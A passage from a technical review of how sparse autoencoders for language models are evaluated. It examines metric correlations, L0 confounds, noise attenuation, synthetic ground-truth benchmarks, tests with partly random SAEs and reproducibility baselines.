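| Both scores depend on L0 | Compare only SAEs with the same L0 | The correlation changes, up or down |

More than one can be true of the same pair of metrics.

#### Different qualities

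P-anneal beats Gated on absorption but loses to it on loss recovered, which is hard to explain any other way. Karvonen and colleagues found the absorption result consistently across separately trained SAEs, so it is unlikely to be noise. A mismatch in L0 doesn't explain the contradiction either, because both scores tend to improve as the number of active latents rises.

An experiment by Chanin shows that the metrics depend on different parts of an SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent still activated on the same tokens but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing with five latents stayed at 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79, because both use only the latents' activations. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR with ten latents deleted fell from 0.21 to zero. Two SAEs can therefore score the same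 on one group of metrics and very differently on another, even without noise.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. It compares six SAEs at one location in Gemma-3 1B using reconstruction error and SAR, a measure of how well the effects of individual latents explain the model's behaviour when they are combined. On three tasks, the correlation with errors in the sign of the combined effects was 0.27 to 0.43 for SAR and −0.11 to −0.01 for reconstruction error. These figures pool 1,800 prompt-level results per task, so they partly reflect differences between prompts and don't show how the six SAEs would rank.

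#### Noise that hides agreement

Random error in two sets of scores weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. If the errors are independent, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two metrics. A metric's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between the SAEs. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and only approximate for ranks.)

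Reliability depends on the panel as well as the metric. Suppose a metric's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the SAEs' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, the reliability is

$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.9$$

In a panel of more similar SAEs, with a standard deviation of 0.0065, the reliability is only 0.3. Two such metrics with a true correlation of 0.8 would have an observed correlation of 0.72 on the first panel and 0.24 on the second. The drop from +0.44 to +0.08 in Chanin's panels could therefore happen even if the true correlation were the same in both.

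However, noise would have to be severe to fully explain the low correlation. A true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.08 only if the reliabilities were about 0.1.

Reliabilities that low are plausible for ranking designs, because the training seed strongly affects many of the scores. But these correlations compare metrics on the same trained SAEs, where only measurement noise can hide agreement between two metrics of the same ability. If a lucky seed gives one SAE an unusually clean latent for attorneys, that SAE really is better at detecting attorneys, and another metric of that ability should also give it a higher score. For default sparse probing at k = 1, most of the variance came from the training seed, so much of it is probably a lasting difference between the trained SAEs rather than measurement noise. The metrics may disagree because each tests different concepts, and each SAE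 happened to learn some of them better than others.

#### L0 as a common cause

Two metrics can also appear to agree because both depend on L0. The panel with the higher average correlation has two SAEs at k = 50 and two at k = 100. Suppose two metrics both give higher scores at k = 100 but disagree completely about which architecture is better:

| SAE | Rank on metric 1 | Rank on metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
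| BatchTopK, k = 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, k = 100 | 2 | 1 |
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | 4 | 3 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = +0.6. If the metrics agreed about the architectures but one ranked k = 100 higher and the other ranked k = 50 higher, the correlation would be −0.6. The average correlation of +0.44 is therefore poor evidence that the metrics agree about BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

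The Matryoshka variants all have k = 100, which removes this effect. That may partly explain why their average correlation is so low. They are also much more alike than the SAEs in the other panel, so comparing the two panels can't separate the effect of L0 from that of noise.

SCR and TPP show how L0 can make two metrics seem opposed. At the usual L0, both rank Matryoshka first and ReLU last. But TPP scores are highest at an L0 above 400, while SCR scores are often highest at moderate values, so the two metrics may rank two SAEs of the same architecture differently if their L0 values are 100 and 500. Karvonen and colleagues explain the TPP result by saying that very sparse SAEs pack several concepts into each latent, but this should apply to SCR as well. The metrics may also differ because SCR uses the latents with the largest effect in either direction, whereas TPP uses only those that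 push the classifier towards the target class.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct test of L0 as a common cause, in their comparison of automated interpretability with steering. Over all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.30. When they compared only SAEs with about the same L0, it averaged 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The value at each L0 was:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
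|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

This is consistent with L0 accounting for part of the overall association, but the drop from 0.30 to 0.17 is only slightly larger than the standard error of the second figure (0.11). Only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. Each group also mixes language models. It contains five SAEs for each of three models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare SAEs on different models. A cleaner test would fix both L0 and the model, but that would leave only five SAEs per group.

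Wang and colleagues also report that the association disappears once they choose the best latents for steering. Their τ of −0.07 is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering, not the final steering score. An SAE that steers badly at first can more easily make a large percentage improvement, so if more interpretable SAEs start out steering slightly better, their percentage improvements will tend to be smaller. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the chosen latents steer.

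### Does weak correlation mean an unreliable benchmark?

The argument from weak correlation to an unreliable benchmark goes roughly like this:

1. SAEs differ in a single underlying quality.
2. A reliable metric measures that quality with little error.
3. Two reliable metrics of the same quality must therefore correlate strongly.
4. The SAEBench metrics correlate weakly on similar SAEs.
5. So at least some of them are unreliable.

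If autoencoder quality has several dimensions, accurate metrics can disagree about which autoencoder is better. Top speed and fuel economy, for example, can both be measured precisely and still rank cars differently. Karvonen and colleagues use eight metrics to cover four separate abilities because improving one ability can make another worse.

The argument works better for different settings of a single metric, where premise 1 is more plausible. Chanin lists consistency across settings among his requirements for a good metric, and disagreement between SCR's settings is stronger evidence against SCR than disagreement between SCR and reconstruction would be. But settings of the same metric can still measure somewhat different things, as with one latent and ten latents in sparse probing.

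If the metrics measure four distinct abilities, metrics of the same ability should correlate more strongly than metrics of different abilities. An average correlation over all pairs can't test this. SCR and TPP are grouped under the same ability but respond differently to L0, which suggests that even a single ability may have more than one dimension.

Strong correlation isn't proof of reliability either, since two poor metrics that both follow L0 will agree with each other.

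### CE-Bench and agreement with a reference

The same problem arises when researchers validate a new metric by comparing it with an old one. *CE-Bench* scores interpretability without a language model as judge, which makes it cheaper and removes the judge's randomness. It uses 5,000 pairs of short stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. The stories in each pair describe opposite versions of a subject. For "computer", one is about an immensely powerful machine and the other about a device that can't add two numbers.

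The method first averages each latent's activation over all the tokens in a story, which gives a vector $V_1$ for the first story and $V_2$ for the second. The contrastive score C is the largest difference between them in any latent. The independence score I measures how far the latents' activations on this pair depart from their average over all the pairs:

$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|$$

$$I = \max |V_1 + V_2 - \overline{(V_1 + V_2)}|$$

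$$\text{score} = C + I - \alpha S$$

S is larger for SAEs with more active latents, so the last term penalizes high L0. The idea behind C is that an interpretable SAE should have a latent that responds to the contrast between the stories. The idea behind I is that it should also have a latent that responds to the particular subject.

Each score is the maximum over latents, so a single latent determines it. With more latents, a 65k SAE has more chances than a 4k one of producing an extreme value, which could partly explain the finding that wider SAEs are more interpretable. The 65k SAEs in that comparison also had the lowest L0, and therefore the smallest penalty.

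The scaling is also unclear. According to the description, the differences are rescaled by their minimum and maximum before the largest is taken. If this happened separately for each story pair, the largest value would be exactly 1 for every SAE, but the example for "computer" has a contrastive score of 109.27. Without rescaling, an SAE could score higher just because its activations are larger.

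To validate the metric, the researchers compared its ranking of 48 SAEs with the ranking by SAEBench's automated interpretability score:

| Formula | Pairs in the same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| C + I | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| C + I − S | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| C + I − 0.25 S | 77.3% | 0.71 |

*CE-Bench* adopted the third formula. Its main claim, a correlation of over 70% with SAEBench, therefore depends on a penalty tuned to agree with SAEBench on the same 48 SAEs. The paper also used this agreement to justify taking the maximum over latents, since averaging over them gave a correlation of only 0.58. The tuning probably inflated the result only a little, because there were so few settings to choose from.

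The missing baseline is a more serious problem. Automated interpretability is often higher at a low L0, and the SAEs cover a wide range of L0, so ranking them by L0 alone might do nearly as well. The table has no row for this. A partial correlation would show how much agreement remains once L0 is taken into account:

$$\rho_{AB \cdot L} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AL}\,\rho_{BL}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{AL}^2)(1 - \rho_{BL}^2)}}$$

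The two interpretability scores have a correlation of 0.71. If each had a correlation of −0.8 with L0, controlling for L0 would reduce the correlation between the scores to (0.71 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.19. If each had a correlation of −0.5 with L0, it would still be about 0.61. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Noise in SAEBench's score could also make the observed correlation of 0.71 understate the agreement. By the attenuation formula, even a perfect measure of interpretability could have an expected correlation with SAEBench's score of only $\sqrt{r}$, where r is the score's reliability. If r were 0.5 on these 48 SAEs, that limit would be 0.71, the same as the observed value. The observed correlation could therefore reflect almost perfect agreement with whatever SAEBench measures, or agreement mostly about L0.

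In either case, the correlation wouldn't show which metric is right about the 23% of pairs they order differently, or reveal a weakness that both metrics share. Both scores use only the latents' activations, so shuffling the decoder directions would ruin the SAE without changing how well the scores agree.

A stricter validation would compare the six tested architectures at nearly the same L0. The penalty would then be almost equal for all of them, so any match with SAEBench's ranking would have to come from the stories alone. This would still only test agreement with SAEBench, but it would be closer to the comparison someone choosing an architecture has to make.

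## Whether higher scores mean better features

Comparing metrics can show that they disagree. To find out which one is right, an evaluator needs SAEs whose quality is known independently. Researchers have tried training SAEs on synthetic activations made from known features, and making part of an SAE random to see whether its scores fall.

### Synthetic data with known features

SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard dataset in the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, replaces the language model with a procedure for generating activations:

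1. Choose 16,384 feature directions at random in a 768-dimensional space and push them slightly apart.
2. For each sample, draw which features are active. Some features are hundreds of times more common than others, and their activity is weakly correlated.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
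4. Give each active feature a strength and add up the results.

An average sample has 34 active features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real language models also have more features than any SAE has latents. The evaluator expects the SAEs to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, of which about 25 are active at once.

Two scores measure how well they do. GT-MCC concerns the decoder. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

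$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent j and $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, both of length 1. GT-F1 evaluates the encoder by averaging the F1 scores of the latents, each used as a detector for its best-matching feature.

Suppose a latent points exactly along its feature and is active whenever the feature is present, but half of its activations occur when the feature is absent. Its similarity to the feature is 1, but its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is only 0.67. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) recommends measuring the directions and the encoder's activations separately, because a single recovery score can't distinguish wrong directions from an encoder that activates the wrong latents.

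The two scores also respond differently to L0. These are the averages over five training seeds that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published:

| Architecture | GT-MCC, L0 = 20 | GT-MCC, L0 = 25 | GT-F1, L0 = 20 | GT-F1, L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| BatchTopK | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| JumpReLU | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.732 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.444 | 0.446 |
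| ReLU | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.578 | 0.556 |

As L0 increases from 15 to 45, GT-MCC rises slowly or levels off. GT-F1 falls steadily for every architecture except Matryoshka, where it peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 30. Extra active latents cause false positives, which lower GT-F1 but don't affect GT-MCC.

Even with known features, the top-ranked architecture can depend on L0 and on the score used. Matryoshka leads on GT-F1 at both values of L0, but on GT-MCC it scores 0.007 below BatchTopK at an L0 of 20. This gap is small but probably real, because the standard deviation between seeds is 0.002 or less for both architectures.

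### Which metrics track the true features

In his audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, one for each of these five architectures at each of seven L0 values, and scored them on synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The audit leaves out automated interpretability and RAVEL, which need real language, and also absorption. It therefore doesn't test two of Matryoshka's five published wins (RAVEL and absorption).

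The probing tasks ask whether a particular feature is active, or a combination of two or three. The combinations stand in for concepts that a model may spread over several features. For example, "the letter L" could be one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and the two ground-truth scores, using features among the 4,096 most common:

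| Metric | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
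| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

If the 35 SAEs were independent, chance alone would give these correlations a standard deviation of about 0.17, so values between −0.3 and +0.3 are weak evidence of any relationship.

Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either ground-truth score. This is lenient, because a metric that only rose with L0 would tend to correlate positively with GT-MCC and so pass. It would also tend to correlate negatively with GT-F1, and TPP at N = 500 shows this pattern. Sparse probing on combinations and SCR at N = 10 correlate positively with both scores, which is better evidence of validity. A stricter test would compare the five architectures at one L0 at a time, but the audit reports only correlations over the whole panel.

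Sparse probing does best overall, but with 16 latents its scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish well between good SAEs. Nearly every trained SAE detects single features with more than 99% accuracy in this setting, while their GT-MCC values range from 0.56 to 0.79. The published ranking uses one latent (k = 1), for which the correlations with GT-MCC are +0.48 to +0.70.

TPP does worst. At N = 10 it has no correlation with GT-MCC and a strongly negative one with GT-F1. Its correlation with GT-MCC is also higher (+0.42) when the tasks use rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to learn. Matryoshka's published win on TPP is therefore poor evidence that its features are better.

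#### SCR

SCR is harder to judge. At N = 10, it correlates with GT-MCC about as strongly as sparse probing does at k = 1. But Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, whose decoder has the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and whose encoder returns their exact activations. Of the 35 trained SAEs, 11 got a higher SCR score than the perfect one at N = 10.

The number of deletions may explain this. A perfect SAE would represent the unwanted cue with only one or two latents, so at least eight of the ten deletions would remove something else. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative at large N, since the extra deletions would do the most damage to the SAEs that isolate a concept best.

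If so, the N at which SCR stops working depends on how many latents a typical concept occupies. Gender in a real language model probably occupies more latents than one synthetic feature does, and deleting 50 latents removes 1.2% of a synthetic SAE but less than 0.1% of a 65k one. The negative correlations at N of 50 and above therefore don't show that the N = 20 used by Karvonen and colleagues was too high. On a smaller synthetic panel of 15 SAEs, the correlation was still positive at N = 20.

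Chanin's other argument against SCR is that its validity depends on the synthetic model. He changed one property of the model at a time, trained five new SAEs on each version, and recalculated the correlation with GT-MCC:

| Synthetic model | SCR, N = 10 | Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (35 SAEs) | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Feature strengths vary 2.5 times as much | +0.90 | +0.90 |
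| Features half as common | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features 1.5 times as common | −0.10 | +1.00 |

Chanin considers SCR's change from +0.90 to −0.10 too large for the choice of tasks to explain. But sparse probing, which he recommends, changes just as much, from 0.00 to +1.00. He attributes the 0.00 to an uneven relationship between GT-MCC and L0 in that version, and something similar could explain SCR's −0.10. With only five SAEs per version, SCR's change is about one and a half times its standard error. This experiment is therefore weak evidence against SCR, and it doesn't show that sparse probing is more robust.

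SCR also depends on the batch size used to train the biased classifier. On a panel that adds the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC was highest at the default batch size of 16 (+0.79) and lower but still positive at 8 (+0.72), 32 (+0.70) and 64 (+0.54). Someone who raises the batch size to save time may get a different ranking of the same SAEs.

Chanin concludes that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs. The evidence supports this for TPP, and for SCR at large N. SCR at small N still seems informative about current SAEs, although the result for the perfect SAE shows that the best SAE won't necessarily score highest.

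### Two rankings from the same synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank Matryoshka first at recovering the true features, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ranks it last on the same data. With k = 20, its recovery score there is 0.309, and the highest score, for TopK, is 0.644. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Study with Matryoshka first | Study with Matryoshka last |
|---|---|---|
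| Recovery measure | GT-MCC, which pairs every latent with a different feature | Average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent, so features can share a latent |
| Architectures | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU, Matching Pursuit | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK |
| L0 | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Width | 4,096 | Not stated for this data |
| Training | 200 million samples, with settings adjusted for this data | Settings from an earlier toy experiment, length not stated |
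| Training seeds | 5 | Not stated |

The two studies don't conflict about which architecture is best overall, because the first didn't include TopK. They barely conflict about Matryoshka and BatchTopK either. At an L0 of 20, the only one they share, BatchTopK leads slightly in both, by 0.007 in the first study and 0.013 in the second. Matryoshka has its clear lead on GT-MCC at an L0 of 25, and the second study has no results between 20 and 100.

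The two studies differ in where JumpReLU ranks and in the size of the scores. At an L0 of 20, JumpReLU is 0.009 behind BatchTopK in the first study and 0.119 ahead in the second. BatchTopK scores 0.753 in the first and 0.322 in the second.

The recovery measure could account for BatchTopK's lower score. Suppose the second study's SAEs also had 4,096 latents, and that its average covers all 16,384 features. Three quarters of the features would then have no latent of their own, and their similarity to the nearest latent would be about 0.13 by chance. If the remaining quarter scored 0.753, the average would be

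$$0.25 \times 0.753 + 0.75 \times 0.13 \approx 0.29$$

This is close to the reported 0.322. But the same calculation gives only about 0.35 for an SAE whose latents are all perfect, so it can't produce TopK's 0.644. Latents that mix several features could raise the average a little, but probably not to 0.644.

The second study's SAEs were therefore probably wider than 4,096 latents, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka must have made poor use of the extra ones. Dead latents are a plausible reason, since both architectures had thousands of them when Vafaii and colleagues used plain training recipes on this data.

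None of this explains why TopK does so much better than BatchTopK, a design so similar that the two often get indistinguishable scores on the SAEBench metrics.

The same contrast appears in the toy experiment that the second study took its settings from. In that experiment, 3,200 independent features shared 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features with a similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

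The researchers suggest that a strict limit on every sample leaves the SAE less room to find alternative solutions. They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified setup, because partly random TopK SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones on a real model. But this argument relies on metrics that can't confirm feature recovery, according to the same paper, so whether TopK has an advantage on real models remains open.

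Matryoshka's advantage may also depend on the data. Its nested dictionaries suit features that form trees, and two thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench-16k do. It did no better than BatchTopK on the toy data, which has no hierarchy. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap, correlation, frequency and hierarchy depth of the features, Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on GT-MCC and GT-F1. But the plain ReLU SAE had the highest GT-MCC when feature strengths varied a lot.

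The most direct way to settle the conflict would be to train TopK SAEs of width 4,096 with the first study's recipe, at an L0 of 25, and score all the architectures with both recovery measures.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests metrics on real language models. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs alongside three versions that keep part of the network at or near its random starting values:

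- A frozen decoder never changes its directions, so only the encoder and the biases learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- A frozen encoder never changes the patterns its latents respond to, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

According to the paper's summary, these SAEs score 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL). These small differences suggest that a high score doesn't require learned features.

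However, those figures come from different partly random SAEs. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
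| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single version matches the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder does as well as the trained SAE on RAVEL but scores 0.126 lower on 5-sparse probing. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on probing but scores far lower on RAVEL.

The paper also tests whether the differences are statistically significant, across two architectures and three model-layer combinations. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on 1-sparse probing, 20 of 30 on RAVEL and all 30 on explained variance. Each version had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

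Some of the close scores are also less surprising than they look, because probing uses only the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is the better test for probing, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.638, no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from raw activation entries.

The soft-frozen decoder is not really random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a new, perpendicular direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). On synthetic data, the average similarity between ReLU latents and true features is also only about 0.6. The RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting value from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a new direction.

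On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version has a RAVEL score between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave the other attributes intact but never change the target one. The scores are probably close because even the trained SAEs hardly edit anything, not because random ones edit well.

The interpretability result is harder to dismiss. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90, from a single run with 200 latents each. In Chanin's audit, scores on a similar test with 200 latents had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the gap is barely larger than the noise.

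#### Shuffled and fully random SAEs

Chanin's shuffled version of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE is a related test. He also built a version with entirely random weights and the same L0 as the original, and used reduced forms of some metrics to score all three:

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
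| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder leaves the top three metrics unchanged, so they can't detect a completely wrong decoder. The fully random SAE does worse on all six metrics. Its interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no".

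A fully random SAE therefore fails, but training only half of an SAE can be enough for most of the score on some metrics.

#### Gaps between architectures

Differences between architectures on probing and RAVEL are often even smaller than the gaps between trained and partly random SAEs. In the *Sanity Checks* experiment, the trained JumpReLU SAE scores 0.017 lower than the trained BatchTopK SAE on 1-sparse probing, and the two differ by 0.002 on RAVEL. Freezing BatchTopK's encoder instead of training it lowers its score by 0.083 on probing and 0.079 on RAVEL.

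Vafaii and colleagues measured similarly small RAVEL gaps between BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Leads of this size may be real, but they don't show that one architecture has found many more of the model's features than another.

Matryoshka's lead on SCR is two thirds as large as BatchTopK's advantage over a random SAE in Ghosh and colleagues' results for the full training budget. But *Sanity Checks* didn't test SCR or absorption, and it didn't include Matryoshka in its experiments on real models. A partly random Matryoshka SAE might keep much of the lead if the nested loss alone is enough to produce it.

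### Comparing reproducibility with random dictionaries

Another possible sign of true features is that separate training runs find the same ones. *Position* (2025) argues that this should be an essential evaluation criterion and reports that TopK SAEs can reach high consistency with suitable training.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which every activation is a multiple of one direction v. Take a positive multiple a, and two latents tilted by an angle θ to either side of v, towards and away from a perpendicular direction u:

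$$d_\pm = \cos\theta \, v \pm \sin\theta \, u, \qquad a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

These two latents reconstruct the activation exactly. A second SAE can do the same with latents tilted towards another perpendicular direction. The cosine similarity between a latent from one SAE and a latent from the other is cos²θ. When θ is 80°, this is only 0.03, so the two SAEs' latents are nearly perpendicular even though both SAEs have zero error.

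Measuring reproducibility requires a baseline, because even random dictionaries contain some similar directions. The best match for a given direction among m random ones in d dimensions has a cosine similarity of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

The similarity expected by chance is about 0.1 for a 65k SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and much higher in smaller models. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations. The average best-match similarity between seeds eventually reached 0.73, 2.44 times the random level, so chance alone would give about 0.30. On one layer of Pythia-410M, the similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

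Reconstruction in the small transformer stopped improving by epoch 20, while reproducibility kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Stopping training at that point would have made the latents look far less reproducible than they could become. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also finds that longer training improves agreement between decoders sooner than agreement between activations. It recommends reporting both, along with reconstruction and a check against known features or practical tasks.

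The training recipe can also artificially raise the similarity between seeds. When Liu reset dead latents during training, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below its level in runs without resets. The resets probably pointed latents in different runs towards the same poorly reconstructed inputs.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.724 between seeds, against 0.034 for random matching. The first figure comes from searching for the most similar partners and the second from drawing partners at random, so the comparison overstates the agreement. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, uses a fairer baseline by running the same search on two random dictionaries of the same size.

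How latents are paired may matter less for rankings. *Beyond SAEs* paired latents from an image model by decoder direction and, separately, by which images activated them. Both pairings produced the same ranking of the methods.

Reproducible latents can still be wrong, because two training runs can learn the same mixture of features. Stability across seeds is therefore not enough to rank architectures.

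### Objections to these tests

Synthetic tests assume that every feature is a fixed direction, but some real features may lie along curves or have more complicated shapes. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, or how strongly they overlap and correlate, so the settings of SynthSAEBench-16k are partly guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and describe the benchmark as a minimum test. They argue that an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

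This is a good reason to take failures seriously but a weaker reason to trust the ranking, because an architecture could outperform others when all features are linear and do worse than them when some aren't.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their results match findings from real models, such as Matryoshka's high SAEBench scores despite its poor reconstruction. This match is some evidence that their synthetic data is realistic. But using the same data to check whether SAEBench scores are valid would then be partly circular, since the two would also agree if both favoured Matryoshka for the wrong reason.

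A different objection to the experiments with random parts is that a metric can rank trained SAEs correctly without proving that any of them has found true features. Exam marks can rank students correctly even if guessing gets half the answers right. *Sanity Checks* presents its results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a rejection of SAEs. Its main claim, that high scores are not sufficient evidence of meaningful features, is compatible with a correct ranking.

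Sparse probing can't detect a shuffled decoder, yet across 35 trained SAEs its scores had a correlation as high as +0.87 with GT-MCC, which depends only on the decoder. This can happen because ordinary training improves the encoder and decoder together, so a test of one is also an indirect test of the other. The link may be weaker for a new architecture that changes how the two relate, so evaluators should also test its decoder directly, for example with RAVEL.
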